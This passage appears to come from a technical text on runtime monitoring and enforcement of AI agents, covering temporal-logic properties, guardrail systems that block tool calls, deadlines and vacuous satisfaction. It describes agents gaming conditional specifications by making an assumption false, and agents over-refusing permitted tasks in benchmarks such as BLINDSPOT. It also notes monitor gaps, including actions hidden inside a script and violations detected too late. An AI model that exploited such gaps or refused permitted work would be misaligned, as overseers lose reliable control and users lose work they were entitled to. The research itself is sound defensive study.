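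Their enforcer chooses its action from the same four verdicts that a monitor can give:

| Verdict on the log so far | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|
| violated for good | halts the agent |
| currently violated | stores the event |
| currently satisfied | releases the stored events and the new one |
| satisfied for good | releases everything and switches itself off |

The result is weaker for guarantee properties than it sounds. Falcone and colleagues count "eventually reply" as enforceable because they let the enforcer release nothing when no prefix is acceptable, even if that violates the property. Their enforcer would hold back all the agent's actions until the agent replied, and if the agent never replied, the customer would still have no answer.

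Overlapping duties cause another difficulty. Suppose each payment needs its own approval, and the events are

pay₁, pay₂, approve₁, pay₃, approve₂, pay₄, approve₃, …

Suppose every payment in a run eventually gets its approval, but at any moment some payment is still waiting. The enforcer would hold everything forever, which breaks transparency. Ligatti and colleagues use an equivalent example, with a program that opens and closes resources, to show that such a requirement is not a renewal property.

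It is a response property, however, and *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) describes the renewal and response classes as equivalent. The two classes differ on finite logs. A set of infinite runs is a response property if *some* set of logs Φ defines it, and here Φ has to include logs in which a payment still lacks its approval. An enforcer that released events at those logs would let every good run through. But if the agent stopped at one of them, an unapproved payment would already have reached the bank.

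### When holding back does not work

Holding actions would be very powerful if it had no drawbacks. Ligatti and colleagues note that if every run ended, every property would be a renewal property. An enforcer could then hold a whole session's actions and release them at the end if the log was acceptable. Real agents cannot work this way, for several reasons.

An agent often needs the result of one action to choose the next. The refund agent may have to put the bank's confirmation number in its reply, but the bank doesn't issue one while the payment is on hold. The enforcer could invent a success message, but the agent might then tell the customer about a payment that never happens. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that needs the answer to an email it sends. An enforcer cannot pretend to send the email, wait for the answer, and then decide whether to send it.

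Some actions also cannot be undone, so the enforcer cannot release them early and correct a mistake later. A database can discard a half-finished transaction because its changes have not taken effect, but nobody can recall an email that a customer has read. Delay can change the result of other actions. If the enforcer holds a currency transfer until tomorrow, the exchange rate may change and the transfer may pay a different amount.

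Finally, some events belong to the environment. Basin and colleagues, whose work Khoury and Hallé extend, separate the events an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe. Khoury and Hallé distinguish four kinds, according to whether the enforcer can suppress an event, insert it, do both or do neither. A plausible classification for the refund agent is:

| Event | Can the enforcer suppress it? | Can the enforcer insert it? | Kind |
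|---|---|---|---|
| request | no | no | observable |
| approve | no | no | observable |
| pay | yes | only with access to the shop's account | suppressible or controllable |
| reply | yes | yes | controllable |
| wait | no | yes | insertable |

Some safety properties therefore cannot be enforced. "No second request before the first is answered" is a safety property, but its bad prefixes end in a request, which the enforcer cannot stop. Acting earlier may not help. To ensure that bank fees never overdraw the account, an enforcer could refuse payments that leave the balance low. It would also refuse those payments in runs where the bank charged no fee, so it would not be transparent.

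To hold an event, an enforcer has to suppress it and insert it later, so Khoury and Hallé require every held event to be controllable. The example with the late approval does not meet this condition, because the enforcer cannot delay the supervisor's decision. If it holds only the payment and the reply, the world sees

request, approve, pay, reply

This violates G (pay → F approve), because no approval follows the payment, but it satisfies the shop's usual rule, "never pay before approval". The attempted run violated that rule, so transparency did not apply and the enforcer could correct the order of the actions. Holding an action back is therefore useful even for safety properties, because the customer gets the refund and the agent is not halted.

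### Refusing a language model's tool call

The theory treats the attempted run as fixed, but a language-model agent can respond to a refusal by trying something else. Several recent systems use this ability.

AGENT-C, which Kamath and colleagues presented in December 2025, keeps a record of past tool calls, their results and relevant data such as the original payment method. Before a proposed call runs, a solver tests whether adding it to the record would break a rule. If it would, AGENT-C makes the model generate a different call. With open-weight models, it can discard part of the generated text and resume generation from that point. Commercial providers do not expose the token probabilities this requires, so AGENT-C must request a whole new call from their models. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the model's context.

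In the τ-bench tests, AGENT-C raised conformance from about 80% to 100% for agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. It also raised conformance to 100% for open-weight models, which had averaged 37.8% without guardrails.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) presents a system called ContrAgent. Each of its contracts pairs a requirement on the agent with an assumption about the environment. For example, if the policy service supplies valid limits, the agent must keep its refunds within them. When a call would break a contract, ContrAgent normally blocks it and tells the model why, for example that it must check the policy first. It can also hide a tool result that violates an assumption, but this does not undo what the tool has already done.

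They tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks in seven domains. The written procedure permits some of the tasks and forbids others. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the results were:

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
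| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The right-hand column roughly measures soundness, and the middle one transparency. The language-model judge was as good as ContrAgent at stopping forbidden tasks, but it also stopped most of the permitted ones.

### Errors in the rules and the log

A soundness proof applies to the formal rule and the logged events, either of which can differ from what the shop cares about.

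Li and colleagues' system VIGIL, from June 2026, uses a language model to translate a skill's written rules into formal ones. A solver then checks each pending call against the run so far. On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of the 72 violations and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 good runs. AgentSpec and Progent, which check one call at a time, caught 34 and 40 violations. Because the runs were recorded, these figures measure detection, not how agents would have reacted to being blocked.

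One of the missed violations happened inside a script that created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. The log showed only the call to the script. One of the false alarms came from an error in translating a written rule into a formal one. The written rule covered bulk changes to a calendar, but the formal version left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

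VIGIL also raised 44 alerts on 216 runs of published skills, and Li and colleagues confirmed 34 of them as violations. In one case, an NVIDIA skill set no limit on retries, and the agent kept resubmitting jobs to expensive processors. Li and colleagues attribute this to a missing liveness specification, although a retry limit would be a safety property.

An enforcer can also detect a violation too late. ContrAgent represents each contract as a formula, simplifies it after every event, and reports a violation when the formula reduces to "false". Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen after the first bad prefix. By then, the enforcer may have let through the action that made the violation inevitable.

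*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses a further problem, which arises when agents rewrite their own plans. In its main example, an agent diagnosing a failed software deployment may select an unreviewed version and may send live traffic to the selected version, but it may not do both without a review in between. After selecting an unreviewed version, the agent might replace its goal with "production responds", which leaves out the review.

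Before the agent can act on a new subgoal, the system checks that every sequence of actions the subgoal allows stays within the permissions of the original task. It checks each action again just before the action takes effect, and blocks it if the evidence is incomplete or out of date.

Zhu and Wang tested this on 96 constructed cases. The system allowed no forbidden states in the 48 cases where the plan drifted from the task, and it let the agent finish in the 48 harmless ones. For comparison, they built an enforcer that checked only the sequence of past and planned actions. It blocked every forbidden sequence but let through 11 cases in which the violation involved something else, such as the resources in use or outdated information.

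### How many of the rules are safety properties

The four systems enforce mostly safety properties while the agent is running. The table sorts their rules by whether a violation can show before the session ends:

| System | Safety properties | Rules that need something to happen | If it has not happened by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT-C | 2 of 5 main rule forms: "before" and "for all" | "after", "sequence" and "exists" | the session ends with an error |
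| VIGIL | 4 of 6 rule forms: absence, precedence, response within a limit, and a ban until some event | response without a limit, and resolution by the end of the run | VIGIL reports a violation |
| ContrAgent | all 4 examples of rules that depend on earlier calls | duties with "eventually" | ContrAgent asks the agent to act, then records a failure |
| Subgoal authorization | all limits on actions, states and resources | the condition for completing the task | the agent cannot mark the task as complete |

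Counting forms does not show how often developers use each one. Kamath and colleagues discuss two τ-bench policies in detail, one on confirming identity and one on refund methods, and both are safety properties. ContrAgent accepts any formula of temporal logic on finite sequences, so its language does not determine what share of policies are safety properties. Xiao and colleagues give four examples: a refund only after a policy check, no changes to a file after a money-laundering check, at most two transfers, and a new confirmation before sending anything once the agent has read untrusted content.

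The last column of the table shows why a session needs an end. Suppose a contract requires a confirmation after every refund. No finite log can show that this requirement was violated, so ContrAgent can only treat the confirmation as pending until the session closes. It then reminds the agent, which may or may not send the confirmation.

ContrAgent can be stricter if the contract requires the confirmation as the *next* action. It then rejects every other action until the agent sends the confirmation. The agent can still end the session without sending it.

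### Enforcement and task success

Enforcement can help an agent complete its tasks. With AGENT-C, task success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller open-weight model, it rose from 25.5% to 53.3% on the retail tasks. Kamath and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent also followed the policy, so some of the gain may come from tasks the agents had previously completed by breaking a rule.

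The improvement still depends on the agent finding a permitted way to do the task. When Xiao and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with the weaker Flash-Lite, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 90% to 68%. Even with the stronger model, success on the healthcare tasks was 83% with enforcement and 90% without it. The agent received the message explaining the block and could have tried again, but did not.

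An enforcer that can insert actions does not remove this dependence. It could meet the requirement "eventually reply" by sending every customer "We are looking into it", without answering anyone's question. To send the right answer, it would have to do the agent's work. Ligatti and colleagues describe one situation in which an enforcer can take over completely, where only one continuation satisfies the property and the enforcer can compute it, but few customer questions meet those conditions.

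Zhu and Wang give each kind of guarantee its own theorem. The first is that the agent's actions always stay within the original task's permissions, provided that every action passes through the system and its model of the task is accurate. This holds even for an agent that refuses every task. The second is that if the agent completes all its subgoals and the main task under the system's checks, the final state meets the task's requirements. They state that the second theorem does not guarantee that the agent terminates or finds a plan.

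## Deadlines in place of "eventually"

A monitor can never report a breach of "every request eventually gets a reply", but it can if the requirement has a deadline. In *bounded liveness*, F≤k replaces the operator F, and F≤k p is true at a position if p is true there or at one of the next k positions. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2007), in *From Liveness to Promptness*, note that this is only shorthand for nested uses of "next":

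F≤3 reply = reply ∨ X (reply ∨ X (reply ∨ X reply))

Whether a run satisfies "reply within k steps of the start", or F≤k reply, depends only on its first k + 1 events. After those events, the requirement is permanently met or violated, so it is both a safety property and a guarantee property.

"Answer every request within k steps", or G (request → F≤k reply), is a safety property. Every violation contains a request followed by k events without a reply, and the log up to that point is a bad prefix. The requirement is not a guarantee property, because the agent could always miss the deadline for a later request.

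Biere and colleagues' state-saving translation also turns a liveness check into a safety check, but it leaves the requirement unchanged, whereas a deadline makes the requirement stricter.

### A counter monitor

A monitor needs only a counter to check a deadline of three steps. The counter is off while no customer is waiting. A request sets it to 3, and every later event except a reply lowers it by one. A reply switches it off. If it reaches 0, the agent has violated the requirement, and no later event can undo the violation.

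| Event | Log that meets the deadline | Counter | Log that misses it | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | 3 | request | 3 |
| 2 | approve | 2 | approve | 2 |
| 3 | pay | 1 | wait | 1 |
| 4 | reply | off | pay | 0: violated |
| 5 | request | 3 | reply | violated |
| 6 | wait | 2 | wait | violated |
| 7 | reply | off | wait | violated |

In the first log, the monitor's verdict is "not yet known" throughout. In the second, the reply comes one step late, after the monitor has already reported the violation.

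A second request must not reset a running counter. Otherwise a customer who wrote again every two steps could go unanswered forever without setting off the alarm. If the shop wants a separate reply to each request, the monitor needs one counter per waiting request. It never needs more than three counters, because a request that has waited past the deadline has already caused a violation.

Long deadlines make the monitor larger. If a step lasts one second, a one-day deadline needs an automaton with 86,402 states, although a program can track the deadline with a 17-bit counter. Methods that build an agent automatically from its requirements also have difficulty with large bounds. Heim and Dimitrova address this problem in *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications*.

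### A fixed bound, some bound or no bound

"The agent answers every request" can mean three things:

- **A fixed bound:** every reply comes within, say, three steps.
- **Some bound:** there is a number k, which nobody has to name, such that every reply in the run comes within k steps.
- **No bound:** every request gets a reply after some finite wait.

The following run separates the last two:

request, reply, request, wait, reply, request, wait, wait, reply, …

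Each customer waits one step longer than the one before. The agent answers everybody, but for any k, some customer waits more than k steps.

Let Bₖ be the safety property "answer every request within k steps". "Some bound exists" is the union of B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on. This union is not a safety property. The run "request, wait, wait, …" violates every Bₖ, but any prefix of it can continue with a reply and endless waits to form a run that meets some deadline, so the violation has no bad prefix. Any log can continue in this way, so the union is a liveness property.

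It is also a persistence property, because it requires that the longest wait so far, including any wait still in progress, eventually stop growing. But neither temporal logic nor a finite automaton can express it. Alur and Henzinger (1998), in *Finitary Fairness*, prove this for a similar property. If a finite automaton could recognize the runs in which the waits have some bound, another could recognize the runs in which the agent answers every request but the waits have no bound. Any finite automaton that accepts a run also accepts one that ends by repeating the same block of events forever. In such a run the waits repeat too, so they have a bound, which is a contradiction.

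A monitor cannot check a bound whose value is unspecified, because no log is enough to show whether it holds. Such a bound is still useful in proofs before deployment, as an assumption about the environment or a claim about the agent.

### Finitary fairness

Alur and Henzinger assume that a bound exists without specifying its value. Their *finitary* weak fairness strengthens ordinary weak fairness by requiring that, for some unknown k, no step that stays possible is postponed more than k times in a row. More generally, the finitary version of a requirement is the union of all the safety properties contained in it that finite automata can recognize. The finitary version of "reply infinitely often" contains the runs in which, for some k, every stretch of k events includes a reply.

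"Finitary Fairness" argues that ordinary fairness is weaker than it needs to be, because it sets no bound on how long an enabled step can be postponed. A fair scheduler with finite memory always has such a bound, and so do processors whose speeds stay within fixed limits, even if nobody knows the limits.

We can sometimes prove more with the stronger assumption. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a payment tool fails at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and works at all others. An agent that calls the tool infinitely often could call it only at those steps and fail every time. If the gaps between calls are bounded, a call must eventually succeed, because the gaps between the failing steps grow larger than the bound.

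Finitary fairness also makes it possible to solve the classic problem of getting processes to agree when they communicate without any timing guarantees, however many of them fail. Under ordinary fairness, agreement cannot be guaranteed if even one process may fail. For programs with finitely many states, though, exactly the same temporal-logic formulas can be proved under either assumption.

Random choices can break the assumption that waits are bounded. If a fair coin decides which of two processes moves next, both move infinitely often with probability 1, but the probability that a single bound covers all their waits is 0. For such a system, we can ask only how likely it is to meet a particular deadline.

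### Prompt temporal logic

The unknown bound in finitary fairness can differ from run to run. A shop making a promise to its customers needs one bound for all runs. Kupferman and colleagues therefore introduced *PROMPT-LTL*, which adds a "prompt eventually" operator to temporal logic. An agent satisfies a PROMPT-LTL formula if there is a single k such that all its runs satisfy the formula when every "prompt eventually" is replaced with F≤k.

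In the earlier example, the agent may change its plan at most once, at any time. Every run satisfies "the agent eventually settles on a plan", but no fixed deadline for settling holds in every run, because the agent could always change its plan one step after the deadline.

Promptness is not a property of single runs, because it fails the pooling test. For each n, an agent that always replies after exactly n waits is prompt, but an agent that can produce all of these agents' runs is not, because no single deadline covers every n.

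In a finite model, an agent that always replies eventually does so within at most as many steps as the model has states. A longer wait would contain a loop, which the agent could repeat forever without replying.

This argument fails if the proof needed a fairness assumption to exclude such loops. In the four-stage refund model, the supervisor may take any finite time to approve, so no bound exists. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) makes the same point about schedulers that can delay a process without limit, and assumes *bounded* fairness instead. If at most five waits can occur before each of the approval, the payment and the reply, the refund agent replies within 18 steps of the request.

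Promptness can be checked without searching for k. Kupferman and colleagues colour the steps of a run in alternating red and green blocks, and require each "prompt eventually" to come true within two blocks. If each block is at most k steps long, each wait is at most 2k steps. For a model with finitely many states, their algorithm only needs the blocks to be finite, because the model then guarantees a bound on the wait. The problem is no harder, in terms of worst-case memory, than ordinary model checking for temporal logic.

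### Clock time

A deadline measured in steps depends on what counts as a step. If a software update splits each payment into two logged events, a reply that used to meet the deadline may now miss it, even though the customer waits no longer. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009), in *Finitary Winning in Omega Regular Games*, count independence from the size of the steps as one of the main strengths of the unbounded "eventually". A bound keeps this advantage as long as the requirement doesn't fix its value.

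The shop can instead measure the deadline in minutes, with a timestamp on each event. "Reply within five minutes" then seems to be a safety property, but this depends on how time behaves. Henzinger (1992) explains the effect in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, and Henzinger's 1991 thesis, *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems*, gives the argument in detail:

| Assumption about timestamps | Class of "reply within five minutes" |
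|---|---|
| none | liveness |
| they never go backwards | neither safety nor liveness |
| they never go backwards, and they eventually pass every limit | safety |

Suppose a customer writes at 12:00 and the log shows a wait at 12:06. The log is a bad prefix if timestamps cannot go backwards, because otherwise a reply marked 12:03 might still follow.

The last assumption excludes *Zeno runs*, in which infinitely many events fit into a finite time (Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues, 2017, *Timed Temporal Logics*). For example, the agent might take a wait step at 12:01, another half a minute later, another a quarter of a minute after that, and so on, so that the clock never reaches 12:02. The customer gets no reply, but after any finite part of this run a reply could still arrive on time.

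The assumption that time keeps advancing is itself a liveness property. It guarantees that the deadline in "reply within five minutes" will arrive, so the requirement doesn't need a separate liveness condition. Henzinger therefore recommends writing such requirements in the style of liveness properties, which is often more intuitive, and proving them with the simpler methods for safety.

A real monitor similarly needs its own timer. If it runs only when the agent logs an event, it will never detect that a crashed agent has missed the deadline.

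*Metric temporal logic* adds time limits to the temporal operators, so the shop can write G (request → F≤5min reply). With real-valued time, no algorithm can decide, for every model and formula, whether the model satisfies the formula.

Language-model agents may handle turn limits much better than clock deadlines. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations when they had between five and nine turns, but did poorly under clock deadlines. One possible reason is that an agent can count turns but has to estimate elapsed time.

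### What a deadline costs

Some agents that miss a deadline would have succeeded with more time. In *JevSpawn* (2026), an agent played the number puzzle 2048 for up to 108 rounds. Its average score was 1,102 without a deadline and 125 with a 300-second limit, because 85% of the timed games ran out of time and scored zero. The longest game without a deadline took 623 seconds, so a 660-second limit would not have cut off any of those games.

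Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that timeouts caused more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark for coding agents. Two versions of the software around GPT-5.4 scored 20 percentage points apart under the default time limit, and a longer limit closed the gap, so the benchmark had been measuring speed as well as ability. A timeout proves that the agent did not finish within the limit but is weak evidence that it could not do the task.

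Deadlines also change how agents work. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, varied the time limit given to Claude Opus 5.5 while keeping the task and tools the same. The model read the limit early and paced its work to fit. With four hours to design an aircraft, it often stopped after about one. A longer limit does not always help, since some agents worked past their best design and submitted a worse one.

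An agent can also meet a deadline with a token answer such as "We are looking into it", so the shop could set a short deadline for acknowledging the request and a longer one for deciding on the refund. The monitor can detect a decision most reliably if the agent must record it in a form.

### Choosing the deadline

Past completion times are a natural starting point for choosing a deadline. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, the agent answered 990 within 12 steps and 998 within 40, and had not answered the other two when the shop closed the cases. A deadline of 12 steps would have raised ten alarms, eight of them for requests the agent later answered. A deadline of 40 would have raised only the two justified alarms, but 28 steps later. The right choice depends on how much harm a needless alarm does compared with a longer wait.

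A developer can often test several deadlines using the same recorded runs. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) did this for a small language model that guides an automatic solver. The model solved an average of 38.2 out of 100 problems within 5 minutes, 42.0 within 10 and 43.0 within 15. These figures are exact because the time limit only stopped runs and did not influence the model's decisions. For an agent that paces itself, as Opus did, the method would work only if the agent did not know the deadline. The method also cannot show what would happen with a longer limit than the recorded runs had.

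If success levels off as the limit grows, it is reasonable to set the limit where that happens. *EpiBench* (2026) tested agents on research tasks with limits of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls. Success rose between 5 and 10 but hardly changed after that, because the remaining failures mostly had other causes, such as misuse of evidence. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired a limit that was too tight, they instead allowed at least 1.5 times what a known correct solution and its tests needed.

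Limits on steps and tokens are deadlines too, but they don't measure elapsed time. An agent that is waiting for a tool generates no tokens, so if the tool hangs, a token budget never expires, just as a deadline never arrives on a stopped clock. Developers therefore often combine limits. In *PAST-Bench* (2026), for example, one agent stops after 50 iterations or 300 seconds, whichever comes first.

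### What happens when time runs out

A deadline determines when the agent has failed, but not what should happen next. A benchmark can just record the failure. *PAST-Bench* gives a timed-out run a score of zero and does not repeat it. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, counts a run that exceeds its limit as a timeout even if the agent has already produced a submission file. A shop that uses an agent to serve customers needs a fallback, because the customer is still waiting after the agent times out.

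One option is to hand the case to a person:

G (request → F≤3 (reply ∨ handover))

This is still a safety property, and an enforcer with a timer can guarantee it by handing over the case at the last permitted step. But an agent that hands over every case also satisfies the formula. The customer still depends on a staff member to answer, so the shop needs a second deadline for its staff.

Another option is to pass the task to a stronger model. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, used recorded runs to simulate a system that tries a small model first and switches to a large one if the small model fails or runs out of time. The simulated system used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours than the large model alone, without losing accuracy. A system that knew the difficulty of each task in advance would have saved only 17.9%. Running out of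 time was a useful sign of difficulty because the small model tended to finish early on tasks it could solve. However, some tasks take longer because the large model starts again from the beginning.

Starting again is safe for a coding task if the software can restore the original files. It is dangerous for refunds, because the first agent may have paid the customer just before time ran out. A second agent that starts from the original request could obtain a new approval and pay again. Both payments would satisfy even the shop's stricter payment rule, since each had its own approval. The handover therefore has to include the first agent's action log, and the software has to stop that agent from acting further on the case.

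## Agents that satisfy safety requirements by doing nothing

An agent that never acts satisfies most of the safety requirements a shop would write for it. Manna and Pnueli describe a classic case in which several processes share a resource, and each has a *critical section*, a stretch of code that uses the resource. The specification requires that no two processes be in their critical sections at the same time. A program in which no process ever enters its critical section meets this specification, because the specification's author forgot to require that a process waiting to enter eventually gets in.

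The refund agent can comply in the same way. Suppose customers keep writing, the supervisor approves every refund, and the agent only waits:

request, approve, wait, request, approve, wait, …

A run in which the agent does nothing satisfies "never pay before approval", the stricter rule that each payment needs a fresh approval, any spending limit and any ban on a tool, but no customer ever gets a refund or a reply.

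### When inaction complies

An agent that never acts satisfies a safety property if each of the property's shortest bad prefixes ends in an action by the agent. If the agent violated the property, one of its runs would begin with such a prefix and so include an action it never took. Rules that forbid the agent's actions, or allow them only after certain events, all have this form. An agent that never acts satisfies any number of these rules at once, so adding more of them never forces it to act.

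Other safety properties require action. The shortest bad prefixes of "the tank never overflows" end when the water passes the rim, which can happen while the controller does nothing. Deadlines such as "answer every request within three steps" require action too. An agent that does nothing also violates "no second request before the first is answered" as soon as a customer sends another.

A rule can also allow an agent never to start a task but forbid it to stop halfway. Suppose the agent must record each payment within three steps. An agent that never pays complies, but one that pays and then freezes before recording the payment does not. Shutting an agent down mid-task can therefore violate a safety property.

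Inaction satisfies some liveness properties too. An agent that only waits meets "payments eventually stop" and "after a stop order, all activity eventually ends".

### Inactivity and vacuity

In logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. The formula G (pay → O approve) is therefore true of an agent that never pays, whether or not it would have waited for approval. This is *vacuous satisfaction*, meeting a requirement only because the situation it governs never arises.

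Inactivity and vacuity often occur together, but they are different. An agent that only waits satisfies the plain ban G ¬pay non-vacuously, because the ban applies at every step and the agent obeys it. A busy agent that answers a hundred customers a day but turns down every refund satisfies the rule about approvals vacuously, because it never triggers the rule.

Ilan Beer and colleagues, who verified hardware designs at IBM in the 1990s, developed an automatic test for vacuity, and Kupferman and Vardi extended it to a larger class of temporal formulas. The test replaces part of a formula with something that makes the whole formula harder to satisfy. If the system still satisfies the stronger formula, the replaced part did not affect whether the system satisfied the original.

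Suppose a model checker has proved G (pay → O approve) for the refund agent. Replacing "O approve" with "false" gives

G (pay → false) = G ¬pay

If the agent satisfies this formula as well, it never pays, so the approvals had no effect on whether it satisfied the rule. If it does not, the model checker returns a counterexample, such as "request, approve, pay, reply" followed by waits. This run violates the stronger formula but satisfies the original one, so it shows the agent following the rule when it pays. Researchers call such a run an *interesting witness*. A developer can read it to check that the agent satisfies the rule in the intended way.

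Whether to substitute "true" or "false" depends on where the replaced part appears in the formula. Because "pay" is in the "if" half, substituting "true" makes the formula stronger. The result is G (O approve), which requires the first event to be an approval. The refund agent does not satisfy it, so the condition "pay" matters to the original rule.

### An audit of learned policies

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, applied this test to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy for choosing actions by trying them and receiving rewards. One task was FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The audited version adds a square called *act*. An agent that steps on it must later visit another square, *reset*:

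F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset)

The agent can reach the goal in eight moves either by passing through *act* and then *reset* or by avoiding *act*. Both routes satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward. Replacing "reset" with "false" strengthens the formula by turning its last clause into G ¬act. Only the route that avoids *act* satisfies this stronger formula, so it satisfied the original clause vacuously, while the other route satisfied it by reaching *reset*.

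Bacchiani scores a whole policy by how often the clause did no work on its successful runs:

V = 1 − Pr(the clause mattered, given that the run satisfies the formula)

A score of 1 means the policy's success never depended on the clause, and a score of 0 means it always did. The score is undefined for a policy that never satisfies the formula, because there are no successes to audit.

The environment could force a high score, so the audit also computes the lowest score that a policy can get while reliably satisfying the formula. On FrozenLake this minimum is 0, so the map does not force policies to avoid *act*. The reward did affect the score. Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three kinds of reward and compared each policy with others that performed about equally well. When the only reward came at the end of a run, for satisfying the formula, the vacuity score averaged 0.24 above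 that of comparable policies. When the reward also reflected how close the run was to satisfying the formula, the score averaged 0.17 below. The ordinary task reward made no clear difference.

The other tasks gave different answers:

| Task | Audited clause | Did the clause matter on successful runs? |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | after *act*, visit *reset* | for some policies, depending partly on the reward |
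| Taxi | after a maintenance warning, visit a certain location | never, because every policy avoided the warning |
| OfficeWorld | collect coffee and mail, in either order | each order was irrelevant in about half the policies |
| Water Tank | after switching modes, stay in the new mode for a while | always, because the tank forces the controller to switch |

The Taxi agents picked up a passenger and dropped the passenger off within 22 steps, as the formula required. But none of the 15 policies ever set off the maintenance warning, so their perfect record is no evidence that they would respond to one. The Water Tank result supports the earlier point about safety properties that concern the world. A controller has to act to keep the water between its limits, and those actions test whether it follows the rules about switching.

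A developer might also want to know whether a clause influenced training. Bacchiani proves that weakening the clause, training again and comparing the policies can mislead. If some policy satisfies the stronger formula with certainty, it also satisfies the weaker one with certainty, so it earns the maximum reward under both. Any difference between the two trained policies may then only reflect which of several equally good policies the training happened to find. Comparing incompatible requirements avoids this problem. When one formula required a visit to *act* and another prohibited it, all 50 training runs for each formula produced policies that did as the formula required.

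### Escaping a conditional requirement

Many requirements on agents depend on the environment, as in "if the bank keeps working, every approved customer gets a refund". An agent satisfies this requirement if it pays the refunds, but also if the bank stops working. If the condition depends partly on the agent's own actions, the agent may be able to satisfy the requirement by making the condition false.

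Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, found robot controllers that satisfied safety requirements by doing nothing. Their software generates a controller, called a supervisor, from a specification that lists the supervisor's duties and the assumptions made about its environment. The supervisor starts one action at a time, such as moving the robot or placing an item, and each action reports completion or failure. The software searches for a strategy that fulfils the duties in every environment that meets the assumptions. If every movement can fail forever, no strategy can guarantee a delivery, so the specification must allow for failure in some way. The team compared two ways of doing this.

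One version puts the allowance into the supervisor's duty:

G F (goal ∨ an attempt fails)

A robot whose attempts fail infinitely often satisfies this formula without reaching the goal, even if some attempts succeed in between. According to Conner and colleagues, the formula still guarantees that the robot reaches the goal if the environment meets its assumptions and only finitely many attempts fail.

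The other version puts the allowance into the assumption about the environment. A *pending* flag goes on when the supervisor starts an action and stays on until that action completes. The assumption is

G F (pending → the action completes at the next step)

The assumption is meant to express that repeated attempts eventually succeed. However, an action can complete only if the supervisor has started it. If the supervisor gives up after a failure, the flag stays on forever and the action can't complete. This makes the assumption false, so the supervisor is no longer required to reach the goal.

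The team tested this version on a simulated robot that had to bring butter and bread from a kitchen to a dining table. In all 44 trials, the software produced a strategy with a trap, a group of states that the supervisor can enter but from which it can never complete the delivery. In one of these traps, the supervisor keeps trying to place an item and never moves the robot again. The computation's peak size did not reveal the traps, since it was within 6% of the peak for the version without the flag that puts the allowance into the duty. Conner and colleagues found them with a program that searches the finished strategy for states with no path to the goal.

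They also added a liveness requirement that, infinitely often, the supervisor either has no action pending or retries the pending one. The software produced a strategy with the same states and transitions, including the trap. Like the other requirements, the new one applied only if the assumption held, so making the assumption false removed it as well.

A safety rule about retries could avoid this, because in that setting the supervisor's safety requirements still apply even if the environment breaks a liveness assumption. For the refund agent, the rule might require the next event after a failed payment to be another attempt or a handover to a person.

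A developer can also choose an assumption that the agent cannot break. The fairness assumption for an unreliable tool, G F call → G F answer, is true if the agent stops calling, so the agent is still bound by its duty. The software that Conner and colleagues used does not accept an assumption of this form directly. It requires each liveness clause to have the form "some condition holds infinitely often", which keeps the search for a strategy manageable.

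### Refusal in language-model agents

When an agent built on a language model does nothing, it is usually refusing. A benchmark that counts only harmful actions gives a perfect score to an agent that refuses everything. Counting completed tasks does not solve the problem. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites earlier work in which an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, more than GPT-4o, because the grader checked results but not whether the agent had done anything to reach them. It also cites a finding that graders for web agents gave zero both to an agent that abstained and to one that leaked a user's credit card.

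Recent evaluations therefore measure both kinds of error. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents in simulated workplaces, in conversations averaging 14.7 turns. In one scenario, a user asks the agent for a summary of a sales report, then for individual customers' records, and finally to send those records outside the company. The simulated user reacts to each refusal, for example by claiming that a manager has already agreed.

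The benchmark assigns each run one of five outcomes. If the policy permits the action, the agent can complete it safely or refuse it unnecessarily. If the policy forbids the action, the agent can refuse correctly or complete it unsafely. The fifth outcome covers runs that a technical failure left undecided. The same refusal message can be correct in one run and unnecessary in another, depending, for example, on whether an approval has expired.

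Asif and colleagues also gave the attack scenarios *safe twins*, closely matched scenarios in which the policy permits the request. The table shows five of the models, with an agent that always refuses added for comparison:

| Agent | Unsafe completions under attack | Safe twins completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 70% |
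| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 62% |
| Always refuses | 0% | 0% |

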